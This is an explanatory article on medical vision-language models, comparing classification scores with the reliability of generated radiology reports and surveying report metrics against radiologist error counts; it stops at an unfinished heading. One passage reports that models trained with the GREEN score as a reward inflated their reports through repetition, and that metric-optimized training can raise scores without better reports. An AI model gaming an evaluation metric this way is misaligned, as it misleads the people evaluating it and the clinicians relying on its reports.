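# Medical vision-language models: why classification scores do not predict reliable free text

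## What do medical vision-language models do, and how are they tested?

A medical vision-language model takes medical images and text as input and produces text. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT scan, a photograph of skin or a microscope view of tissue. The input text is usually a question or an instruction. Developers build these models to draft radiology reports, answer questions about an image, write captions and name diseases. Well-known examples are Google's Med-PaLM M and MedGemma and Microsoft's LLaVA-Med. General models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini series also accept medical images.

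Developers mostly compare medical vision-language models by label scores, meaning any score for choosing from a fixed set of answers. A hospital that wants drafted reports needs free text that describes the image accurately. It is unclear how well a good label score predicts that accuracy, and this depends partly on how the models produce their output.

### From image to words

Most current designs have three parts, as described in the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026). An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector, also called a "projector" or "adapter", converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then uses the converted image and the user's prompt to write the response.

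Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the image encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, that averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, and that a linear projection, which is a single matrix multiplication, fits the vectors to the language model. Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the 256 vectors enter the model alongside these as "visual tokens", each covering roughly 56 by 56 pixels of the image. For medical use, Google trained the encoder further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them small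 patches of tissue slides, and released it separately as MedSigLIP.

LLaVA-Med has the same three-part design. In *LLaVA-Med* (2023), Li, Wong and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 600,000 captioned figures from biomedical articles, and kept the image encoder and language model frozen. This step aligned the image vectors with words the language model already had. The design is common, but Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder and feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026).

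The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and all the tokens it has already produced, as *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating structured reports, describes. If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

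P(y₁, …, y_T | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | v, x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model ends the text by producing a special end marker, so the same process determines both length and content. The formula does not require any given word to depend on v. For example, "edema" is a likely next word after "there is no evidence of pulmonary" for almost any chest X-ray, because radiologists write that phrase so often.

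### One X-ray, four tests

Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) shows a chest X-ray with the radiologist's impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report. The radiologist found consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the lower left lung, a small to medium left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and similar but lesser findings on the right. A tester could use this image to test a model in four ways.

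The simplest test leaves out the language model, so the system writes no text. The tester runs the X-ray through the encoder and measures how close the resulting vector is to the vector for a phrase such as "pleural effusion". Alternatively, the tester fits a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to the vectors of labelled images. Both methods give one number per finding, and a person has to choose the cut-off above which the finding counts as present. With the phrase method, MedSigLIP reached an area under the curve of 0.914 for pleural effusion, which means that an X-ray with an effusion scored higher than one without in about 91% of random pairs.

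A multiple-choice question uses the whole model. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. They asked whether there was evidence of a named finding and told the model to begin with YES or NO. For skin photographs, the MedGemma developers offered four conditions, the correct one and three drawn at random. In both cases the tester has already decided which finding matters and named it, so the model only has to choose. Random guessing would score 50% on the first test and 25% on the second.

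Both tests produce "classification" scores, but they measure different systems. MedGemma's published classification scores come from the whole model writing out its choice, and its developers warn that a classifier built on its encoder, MedSigLIP, might do better. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that MedSigLIP alone did beat MedGemma on four sets of skin images, by about 10 percentage points on average.

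An open question provides no answer options, so the model determines the terms, amount of detail and degree of doubt in its answer. For the X-ray above, the developers asked MedGemma 4B, the four-billion-parameter version, to describe the image briefly and give the most likely condition. It described a significant opacity in the lower left lung that suggested "a possible pleural effusion or consolidation", and described the right lung as relatively clear.

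The open questions in standard tests of visual question answering (VQA) are usually much narrower. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the widely used VQA-RAD set, for which clinical trainees wrote questions about 315 images. Its closed questions have a yes/no answer or some other limited choice, such as "Is the mass on the left or right?" Its open questions have no such limits and may have several correct answers. Still, the median answer in the set is one word long, and a question like "where is the lesion?" reveals that there is a lesion. The best early system got 60.6% of the closed questions right and 25.4% of the open ones. These scores have different baselines, since answering "no" to every closed question would have scored 48.9%.

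A model writing a full report must decide nearly everything itself, including which of many possible findings to mention, which to rule out, which side each is on, how large and how certain it is, and when to stop. For this format, Wang and Li prompted models to describe all visible findings, with locations and severity. GPT-5.1's descriptions averaged 2,084 characters, compared with 339 for its replies to the yes/no question. MedGemma's developers had it write both the findings section and the impression. A yes/no question about effusion in the X-ray above requires one judgment, while a good report must assess effusion on each side of the chest and also cover the consolidation, the heart and anything else the radiologist would expect to read about.

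### When "open" answers come from a list

Some published scores for open VQA come from systems that pick each answer from a list of the distinct answers in the training data, rather than writing one. In the MedGemma paper, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (*Nature Medicine*, October 2026), Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues left such systems out of their comparison. They point out that the method turns an open question into classification with a limited vocabulary.

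Li and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2023, adding that the usual datasets inflate the method's scores because almost every test answer also occurs in training. VQA-RAD has only 486 distinct answers to its 1,515 freely worded questions. On its open questions, Li and colleagues list a score of 67.6 for BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images to texts and was choosing among known answers. Their own LLaVA-Med, which used BiomedCLIP's image encoder but wrote its answers, scored 64.75. BiomedCLIP's slightly higher score doesn't show that it was better at open answering, because it had done an easier task. An "open" VQA score is therefore evidence about free text only if the model wrote its own answers.

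### What a label score counts

Label scores can also mislead, most seriously when the test set is unbalanced. In Wang and Li's yes/no questions, the finding was present 79% of the time. The table below compares two models on 100 such questions. One always answers "yes", and the other is an invented model that can distinguish present findings from absent ones, though imperfectly.

| | Always "yes" | Imperfect reader |
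|---|---|---|
| Finding present, answer "yes" | 79 | 60 |
| Finding present, answer "no" | 0 | 19 |
| Finding absent, answer "yes" | 21 | 5 |
| Finding absent, answer "no" | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 76% |
| Specificity | 0% | 76% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76% |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and the useless model scores highest on it. Sensitivity is the share of present findings that the model reports as present, and specificity is the share of absent findings that it reports as absent. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that gives the same answer to every yes/no question scores exactly 50%.

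F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer) and recall (how often it gives that answer when the answer is correct), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. The always-"yes" model has an F1 of 0.88 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro F1 is 0.44. The meaning of a macro F1 score depends on what the classes are. For chest X-rays, the MedGemma developers average over conditions such as edema and effusion. If the F1 for each condition covers only the "present" answers, a model that always answers "yes" can still score well on common conditions.

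Two real models behaved much like the always-"yes" model. LLaVA-NeXT, a general open model, and Gemini 3 Flash answered "yes" by default on Wang and Li's yes/no questions, so their balanced accuracy was only 50.0% and 52.7%. They also had the lowest error rates of the six models in that format, about 21%, which is almost exactly the share of questions whose right answer was "no". GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8%, but the best balanced accuracy, 74.2%. The ranking therefore reverses depending on the metric, as it does in the table.

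The opposite imbalance is also common. In 2025, MedGemma 4B had an accuracy of 85.9% but an F1 of only 59.7% on a set of X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). After Sellergren and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on the same collection, it gave the majority answer every time. They used balanced accuracy for these comparisons, which reveals this failure.

### Fabrication, omission and grounding

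Free text can contain more kinds of error than a label can. A fabrication is a finding or detail in the text that the image does not support. An omission is a finding in the image that the text leaves out. "Hallucination" usually means fluent output that the input does not support, which includes fabrications, but Wang and Li also use the word for omissions and for errors of side, severity and reasoning.

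MedGemma's answer about the X-ray with the effusion described the right lung as relatively clear, but the radiologist had noted milder findings on that side. A yes/no question about pleural effusion would not have caught this omission, because the effusion on the left side is enough to make "yes" correct.

Fabrication is harder to establish. In another example from the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the model described a large left pneumothorax "with a chest tube in place". The radiologist confirmed the pneumothorax in the impression but did not mention a tube. The tube may still have been there, since an impression is a summary and can leave out equipment, and only the image would show whether it was. Wang and Li, like many others, define fabrication by comparison with labels that a program extracted from the radiologist's report, so a true statement can count as a fabrication if the radiologist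 did not write it down.

Grounding is the degree to which an output depends on what the image shows, which is separate from whether the output is correct. The model that always answers "yes" is right 79 times in 100 with no grounding, and "the heart size is normal" will be true of many patients even if the model writes it regardless of the image. Ungrounded sentences are dangerous mainly for patients who differ from the usual case, for whom the image matters most.

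### The claim

In *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs*, Lee, Abdul Halim and Goh (2025) wanted to generate image captions accurate enough to use as search queries for Malaysia's national clinical guidelines. They say that earlier research tested models such as LLaVA-Med and MedGemma mainly on classification and short-answer visual question answering (VQA), and they consider the models' ability at these tasks firmly established. They write that moving from a single correct label to reliable free text "introduces a host of new challenges in factuality and evaluation".

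This is a reading of the literature, not an experimental result. It combines the claim that the models are better at labels than at text with the claim that researchers have measured labels better than text. Mehmood and colleagues support the second claim, finding that the benchmark evidence for classification and retrieval is generally more mature than that for open-ended generation. However, the models could still write good text even if the evidence about it is thin.

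The claim therefore has to be tested, beginning with its premise that the models can already classify images. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, MedGemma before fine-tuning chose the correct class, out of seven, for fewer than 9% of 68 skin images, which does not establish that ability. Free text can also carry information that a forced answer loses. From "a possible pleural effusion or consolidation", a doctor can see that the model's output does not separate the two, while a yes/no format would hide that doubt and the answer would simply be marked right or wrong. Some of the apparent weakness of generated reports may also come from the scoring, because most automatic scores are based on comparing the text with what a radiologist wrote, without using the image.

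## How is generated medical text scored?

Testers need only an answer key to score a label, but they usually score a generated report by measuring how closely it agrees with the reference report, the radiologist's original report on the same image. The scores compare different things, from single words to whole clinical findings, so they detect different errors.

Suppose the reference report reads "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." and a model writes "Pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." Omitting "No" changes only one word, but it turns a reassuring statement into a possible emergency.

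### Comparing words

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are these four shares, r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output, then

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short outputs. It equals exp(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Apart from capitals and punctuation, every word sequence in the example's output also occurs in the reference, so all four shares are 1. Only BP lowers the score, to exp(1 − 6/5), or about 0.82.

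ROUGE-L, originally a score for summaries, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Here that series has five words, so precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6, and F1 is about 0.91. The harmless paraphrase "Both lungs are fully expanded. There is a little fluid around the left lung." shares only the word "left" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.10.

BERTScore was meant to give credit for paraphrases. A language model converts each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore pairs each output word with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision, then does the same in the other direction to get recall. "Cardiomegaly" can now match "enlarged heart", but a missing "no" still affects only a small part of the average. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from MAIRA-2,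 a Microsoft report generator, with a report containing no findings on 150 chest X-rays. The empty report's win rate was 90.7% by BERTScore, counting ties as half a win, but 6.7% by RadGraph F1, which compares clinical content.

### Comparing findings

For CheXpert F1, a program processes both reports and marks each of 14 standard labels, such as edema or pleural effusion, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The tester treats the reference report's labels as correct and scores the generated report like a classifier. This score is often called CheXbert F1, after a newer labelling program. In the example, the generated report has one correct positive label (effusion) and one false positive (pneumothorax), and it misses no positive labels, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

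Other ways of averaging give different scores for the same error. Macro F1 over the two conditions is 0.5, because effusion scores 1 and pneumothorax 0. If the tester counts agreement over all 14 labels and treats unmentioned findings as absent, 13 match and accuracy is 93%. The false pneumothorax lowers all these scores, but changing the effusion from "small left" to "large right" would not affect them, because the label stays the same. Findings outside the list also have no effect.

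RadGraph F1 covers more detail. A program extracts entities (observations and body parts) and marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain. It also extracts relations between entities, for example that "small" modifies "effusion". In a common version, the score is the average of the entity F1 and the relation F1. If the program parses the example correctly, each text has five entities, and four match, since pneumothorax is absent in one text and present in the other. All three relations match. The score is (0.8 + 1.0)/2, or 0.9, almost as high as the ROUGE-L score. The false pneumothorax lowers the entity F1 no more than a wrong "small" would have.

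*Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2022) introduced RadCliQ, a regression that predicts how many errors a radiologist would count in a generated report. Its inputs are BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity between the label vectors of the generated and reference reports. A lower score is better. Combining these measures helps when they have different weaknesses, but RadCliQ can't detect an error that barely changes any of them, and its score does not show which finding was wrong.

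### Counting errors

More recent scores use an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output. *GREEN* (2024) describes a judge that its developers trained on error analyses written by GPT-4. It sorts errors into six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, comparisons with an earlier scan that the reference does not contain, and omitted comparisons. It also classes each error as clinically significant or not. The score is

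GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

The example has one matched finding and one significant error, so it scores 0.5. A report with nine matched findings and the same false pneumothorax would score 0.9, so padding a report can raise its score. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which another team used GREEN as a training reward and got reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. The instructions to the judge are also contradictory. As reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), they require counts of false and missing findings, but then limit the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports.

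GREEN gives every significant error the same weight. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, instead weight abnormal findings by urgency: 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that changes treatment without being urgent, 0.25 for a minor one and 0 for an expected or benign one. Normal findings earn nothing. If the details of the matched findings are right, the score is

S = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all reference findings

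When false findings outweigh correct ones by an amount A, the score is −A/(1 + A), which stays above −1. If the false pneumothorax counts as urgent, with a weight of 1, and the correct effusion has a weight of 0.5, then A is 0.5 and the example scores −0.33. A template that calls everything normal scores 0, so the output scores worse than the template. That seems right, because the template would miss a small effusion, while the output could send a doctor looking for a collapsed lung.

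RadMatch reports counts rather than fractions, mainly the number of significant errors per report. Its judge extracts the findings from both reports, pairs those that concern the same thing and grades the differences. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but they downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had graded as significant.

### Checking claims

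RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its faithfulness score starts from the output alone. A language model splits the output into separate claims and checks each against a source text:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the output

A model could describe an X-ray with a large pneumothorax by making ten claims about the heart, the bones and the rest of the lungs, and never mention the pneumothorax. If the source supports eight of those claims, the faithfulness score is 8/10, or 0.8. The denominator includes only claims the model made, so no omission can lower the score, however serious. When the input is an image, there is also no retrieved document to check the claims against, so the tester has to substitute a reference report or caption.

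RadFact, which Microsoft researchers introduced with MAIRA-2, applies a similar check in both directions, so it also measures the share of the reference's claims that the generated report supports. The missing pneumothorax therefore lowers the score, but by no more than a missing remark about old rib fractures would.

### What a judge cannot see

An LLM judge can also give a single overall grade. In *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), a set of French medical exam questions without images, Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each written answer with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 10. Bazoge chose a judge from outside the tested model families to reduce bias, and also reported word-based scores. Such grading tolerates paraphrase, but a 7 could mean one dangerous error or several trivial ones.

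A judge that reads only the generated and reference texts also needs the reference to be complete. Schwartz and colleagues point out that if the radiologist and the model both leave out the same finding, comparing their texts cannot reveal the omission. Their score, RadRef, uses the X-ray instead of a reference text. They ask a vision-language model about up to 69 findings, each in two opposite forms ("Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?"), so that a tendency to answer "yes" cancels out. The score is higher when the report's claims agree with the resulting probabilities.

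RadRef ranked 73.1% of report pairs in the same order as radiologists, excluding ties, when MedGemma 27B read the images. With MedGemma 4B, the figure was 43.3%, no better than chance. The smaller model tended to classify findings as present when the report under test asserted them and the reference denied them, so it was poor at catching false findings. When a model replaces the reference report, the text score depends on how well that model classifies images.

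### Expert ratings

Radiologists can compare a report with the image and judge what an error would mean for the patient. Researchers use their ratings as the standard for testing automatic scores, but these ratings are slow to collect and can be inconsistent. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists assigned generated reports to risk categories and agreed on 55% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30.

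Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists check 200 reports, half of them generated, on 100 X-rays. The reliability of one reader's error count was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from the reports themselves. Averaging the two readers' counts raised it only to 0.35. Radiologists seem to disagree more about whether an error is important than about whether it exists. When Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists read 300 CT reports containing planted errors, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

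### How well do the scores match radiologists' error counts?

The last two figures are values of Kendall's tau, the usual measure in this field of how closely two rankings agree. Tau is the share of report pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Most scores have been validated on ReXVal, a set of 200 reports in which six radiologists counted errors. Corbière and colleagues compared ten scores on ReXVal and three other sets. These are RadEvalExpert, which contains 624 reports that three models generated, RadPref, which contains 200 reports that three radiologists marked, and their own CT set. The table gives tau for nine of the scores. The ReXVal column covers all errors, and the other columns cover only significant ones.

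| Score | ReXVal (200) | RadEvalExpert (624) | RadPref (200) | Body CT (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
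| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Even ROUGE-L does reasonably well on ReXVal. On RadEvalExpert, the set made up entirely of model-written reports, the word-based scores and RadGraph F1 are almost unrelated to the number of significant errors. Counting only significant errors may explain part of the drop, but RadPref also counts only those, and the drop there is much smaller. All four LLM-based scores in the table do better than the five older ones on every set except ReXVal, where RadFact only equals RadGraph F1 and falls below RadCliQ. RadMatch does best on every set, but its own developers ran the comparison.

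ReXVal is an odd test for generated text because no model wrote its candidate reports. For each of 50 X-rays, the dataset's makers picked four real reports about other patients, each of which scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic metrics. Pooling all 200 reports also mixes easy X-rays with hard ones. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a tau of 0.546 with the error count, about the same as ROUGE-L's in the table.

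They therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray. ROUGE-L agreed with the radiologists on 50.2% of pairs and BLEU on 45.1%, neither distinguishable from chance. CheXbert F1 reached 59.3%, RadGraph F1 65.3%, GREEN 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to BLEU, because one candidate report for each X-ray was chosen for its high BLEU score. It still suggests that much of the agreement in older validations came from differences between patients. *ReEvalMed* (2025) likewise argues that a high correlation on ReXVal is not enough to show that a score is clinically reliable.

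In the same comparison on RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's advantage over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10. *RadEval* (2025), which introduced this set, found GREEN the most reliable single score for significant errors and found no score that tracked insignificant ones.

Baharoon and colleagues split ReXVal into its four groups of 50 candidates and found a tau between 0.12 and 0.35 for RadCliQ, far below the 0.61 in the table. They counted only significant errors, which may explain some of the difference.

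Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on the right ranking, for instance that missing an urgent finding is worse than inventing a benign one. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN 10, RadGraph F1 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. CRIMSON's perfect result is weak evidence in its favor, because the same team designed the score and the cases around the same principles. The older scores' failures are more informative, because the cases require only ordinary clinical judgment.

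The choice of judge appears to matter little, provided the judge is capable. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight language models, and six of them, including the open Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a tau between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal. The small MedGemma 1.5 4B fell to 0.17 on the CT reports because it often failed to produce a valid list of matches. Asking the main judge for the number of significant errors in a single step worked about as well as the full RadMatch procedure, but the longer procedure lets a radiologist check each error it counts.

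### Rankings on ReXrank

ReXrank is a public leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports. It scores models with several metrics on several datasets, including MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, IU-Xray from Indiana and CheXpert Plus from Stanford. Readers can therefore see how much a model's rank depends on the choice of metric and dataset.

Sellergren and colleagues conclude that different models excel on different metrics and datasets. When they consulted the leaderboard on February 9, 2026, MedGemma 4B had the highest GREEN score on the IU-Xray and ReXGradient datasets but was in the middle of the table on the other two. Microsoft's *UniRG* page reports that its model UniRG-CXR had the best overall result as of January 22, 2026. According to *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, its developers trained it to optimize evaluation metrics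 directly. Such training may well improve the reports, but the GREEN experiment with padded text shows that it can also raise a score without improving them.

Even the same score means different things on different datasets. Corbière and colleagues tested ten models on three of ReXrank's datasets and compared them with a fixed text that describes every patient as normal. On IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy, the best model averaged 0.37 significant errors per report, barely fewer than the fixed text's 0.38. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model averaged 2.08 errors, a larger improvement over the fixed text's 2.53.

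### Why 0.30 and 89% do not show a gap

MedGemma 4B scores 89% for classifying chest X-rays and, after extra training on writing reports, has a RadGraph F1 of 0.30 for the reports it generates. The two scores are in different units, so the 59-point gap between them does not show how much less accurate the model's text is than its labels.

The 89% is a macro F1 over five conditions, not an accuracy, and it was measured on images whose labels radiologists had reviewed. Sellergren and colleagues report a macro F1 of 40.5% for the same model on another test set from the same collection. The label score thus differs by 48 points between the two test sets, before any text is involved.

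RadGraph F1 measures how much a generated report overlaps with a radiologist's report, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the statements are true. The example with the false pneumothorax scored 0.9, while the correct paraphrase about expanded lungs and a little fluid would score close to 0. A score of 1.0 is not a realistic target, because the model would have to choose the same findings as one particular radiologist and describe them in nearly the same terms. The highest score Sellergren and colleagues list is 0.346, for MAIRA-2, which wrote only the findings section.

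To properly measure the gap between classification and free-text performance, a tester would need the same model to generate both labels and free text for the same images. The tester would extract the same findings from both and score them with the same formula, counting fabrications and omissions separately.

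## What did Med-PaLM, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma score on labels and on text?

None of the developers' papers on these models contains such a matched test. They usually give a label score from one set of images and a text score from another, and the two scores sometimes come from different versions of the model. Google's 2023 paper on Med-PaLM M comes closest. In it, the model identified five common chest findings better in its reports than in its direct answers about them.

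The results for the Med-PaLM models and LLaVA-Med date from 2023 and are outdated. The first version of MedGemma is more recent, from July 2025, but several of the general models its developers compared it with already have successors.

### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Google has used the name Med-PaLM for three models. Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 read only text, so their scores don't show how well they interpret images. Med-PaLM M (the M stands for "multimodal") also takes images.

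The label scores for the text models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 come from medical question sets. On MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM answered 67.2% correctly and Med-PaLM 2 86.5%. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) also lists Med-PaLM 2 at 72.3% on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and 81.8% on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical papers.

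Google also had clinicians rate long written answers to health questions. Karan Singhal and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that raters found 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers consistent with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. But they found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and only 1.4% of the clinicians'. For Med-PaLM 2, physicians compared answers to 1,066 consumer questions and preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. The exception was whether an answer contained inaccurate or irrelevant information. Both models therefore did worst on adding unwanted content, an error that can't occur in a multiple-choice answer.

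### Med-PaLM M: better findings in the reports than in the answers

Google made Med-PaLM M by fine-tuning PaLM-E, a vision-language model developed for robots, on 14 biomedical tasks at once. It comes in three sizes, with 12, 84 and 562 billion parameters. The model generates text for every task, and for classification it picks from a list of options in the prompt. Chest X-ray reports made up 60% of the training mixture and chest X-ray classification 12%.

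The paper's main results table gives the best score for each metric from any of the three model sizes, so its label and text scores often come from different models. The table below lists each size separately. All the scores come from MIMIC-CXR, and the five findings are atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

| Med-PaLM M | 12B | 84B | 562B |
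|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification, area under the curve | 76.7 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| Direct classification, macro F1 (5 findings) | 38.3 | 36.8 | 41.6 |
| Reports, macro F1 (5 findings) | 50.6 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Reports, RadGraph F1 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Reports preferred to the radiologist's | 34.1% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Errors per report | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Omissions per report | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

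At every size, macro F1 is 8 to 15 points higher for the findings in the reports than for the direct answers. One would expect the reports to score lower if the model could classify images but not describe them.

The two scores are not exactly comparable. The prompt for a report included the reason for the examination, such as suspected pneumonia, which can hint at the answer. The model's training also included five times as much report writing as X-ray classification, and the two scores may not be based on the same images and labels.

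F1 also depends on how readily a model answers "present". Tu and colleagues trained another 84B model without any chest X-ray classification. It was worse than the regular model at ranking X-rays with a finding above those without (area under the curve 73.9 against 78.4), but its macro F1 was higher (44.0 against 36.8). The regular model's low F1 must therefore come partly from how it converted its probabilities into answers, so its direct answers understated how well it could tell the X-rays apart.

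In the same experiment, training on labels improved the reports only slightly. RadGraph F1 was 26.7 with it and 26.1 without it, and no other report score gained more than a point. Tu and colleagues fairly describe this as positive transfer between the tasks.

The 562B model had the highest classification scores on both measures, but radiologists liked its reports least and found the most errors in them. This is weak evidence because there were only three models and the differences between them were small. Tu and colleagues suggest that the largest model's shorter training and wordiness may have made its reports worse.

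### What the radiologists found

Four thoracic radiologists in India assessed the reports on 246 X-rays. In the first task, one radiologist per X-ray ranked four unlabelled versions of the findings section: the original and one from each of three model sizes. The original came first in 37.1% of cases and the 84B model's version in 25.8%. The widely quoted 40.5% is the share of cases in which the 84B model's version ranked above the original, so the raters preferred the original in about six cases out of ten.

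In the second task, all four radiologists checked every generated report against the X-ray and the original report, marking errors and omissions. An error was a false statement about a finding's presence, location or severity. They found one error for every four reports by the 84B model and one omission for every eight.

According to the results section, the 0.25 figure covers all errors of presence, location or severity. Only a subset of these are clinically significant, although the paper's introduction describes them all that way. Tu and colleagues did not count references to earlier scans or extra views that did not exist, which they treat as artifacts of the training data. They had also removed cases whose original report mentioned an earlier examination or several views, so the remaining cases suited a model that takes one image as input.

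These choices help explain why 0.25 significant errors per report is so far below the 2.08 that Corbière and colleagues found for the best of ten models on MIMIC-CXR. Corbière and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it saw only the generated report and the original. Tu and colleagues' radiologists also saw the X-ray, so they could accept a true statement that the original report lacked.

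In a smaller test, Tu and colleagues asked Med-PaLM M whether chest X-rays showed signs of tuberculosis, although it had no training on tuberculosis labels. Of the 138 X-rays, 58 showed signs of the disease. The 12B model got 87.0% of the yes/no answers right, the 84B model 82.6% and the 562B model 87.7%. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, the 12B model could not describe the image coherently in the example they published, even though its yes/no answers had been more accurate than the 84B model's.

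The 84B model correctly labeled the X-ray abnormal and described the most important sign, a cavity in the upper right lung. But it also described the left lung as appearing clear when, according to the radiologist who reviewed the text, it contained a second, smaller cavity. The radiologist also noted that the model had missed a large dense area in the lower right chest. A response can therefore contain both a correct label and a false sentence, though one example can't establish how often such errors happen.

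### LLaVA-Med: learning from captions

Li and colleagues first trained LLaVA-Med on captioned figures from research articles, then taught it to hold a conversation. For the second stage, they gave GPT-4 the captions of 60,000 figures, often with sentences from the article that mentioned the figure. Using only this text, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers as if it could see the image. LLaVA-Med learned to give the same answers from the image.

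This was a cheap way to obtain training data, and the two stages took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors. But a caption often contains information that its image does not. One caption in the paper identifies a lung lesion on a CT scan as the patient's primary malignant tumor, and another gives the day of the hospital stay on which an X-ray was taken. Training a model to reproduce such details teaches it to state things that the image does not show.

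Li and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on three VQA datasets: VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which cover radiology, and PathVQA, which covers microscope images and other pathology. The scores below are for the version with BiomedCLIP's image encoder, before and after this fine-tuning. They show accuracy on closed questions and recall on open questions.

| LLaVA-Med | VQA-RAD closed | VQA-RAD open | SLAKE closed | SLAKE open | PathVQA closed | PathVQA open |
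|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.7 | 37.8 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 11.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.1 | 64.8 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 39.6 |

LLaVA-Med was not a good classifier without fine-tuning on the dataset it was tested on. It scored 49% to 61% on closed questions, most of which have two possible answers, so it did not do much better than guessing. Its reputation for answering closed questions well comes from the fine-tuned versions.

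After fine-tuning, closed scores are 51 points higher than open scores on PathVQA and 18 points higher on VQA-RAD, but on SLAKE the open score is slightly higher. Li and colleagues suggest that open questions may be ambiguous when nothing limits the expected answer. The MedGemma developers later dropped PathVQA from their training data because of possible quality problems, so the dataset may account for part of the PathVQA gap.

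### Why recall forgives false text

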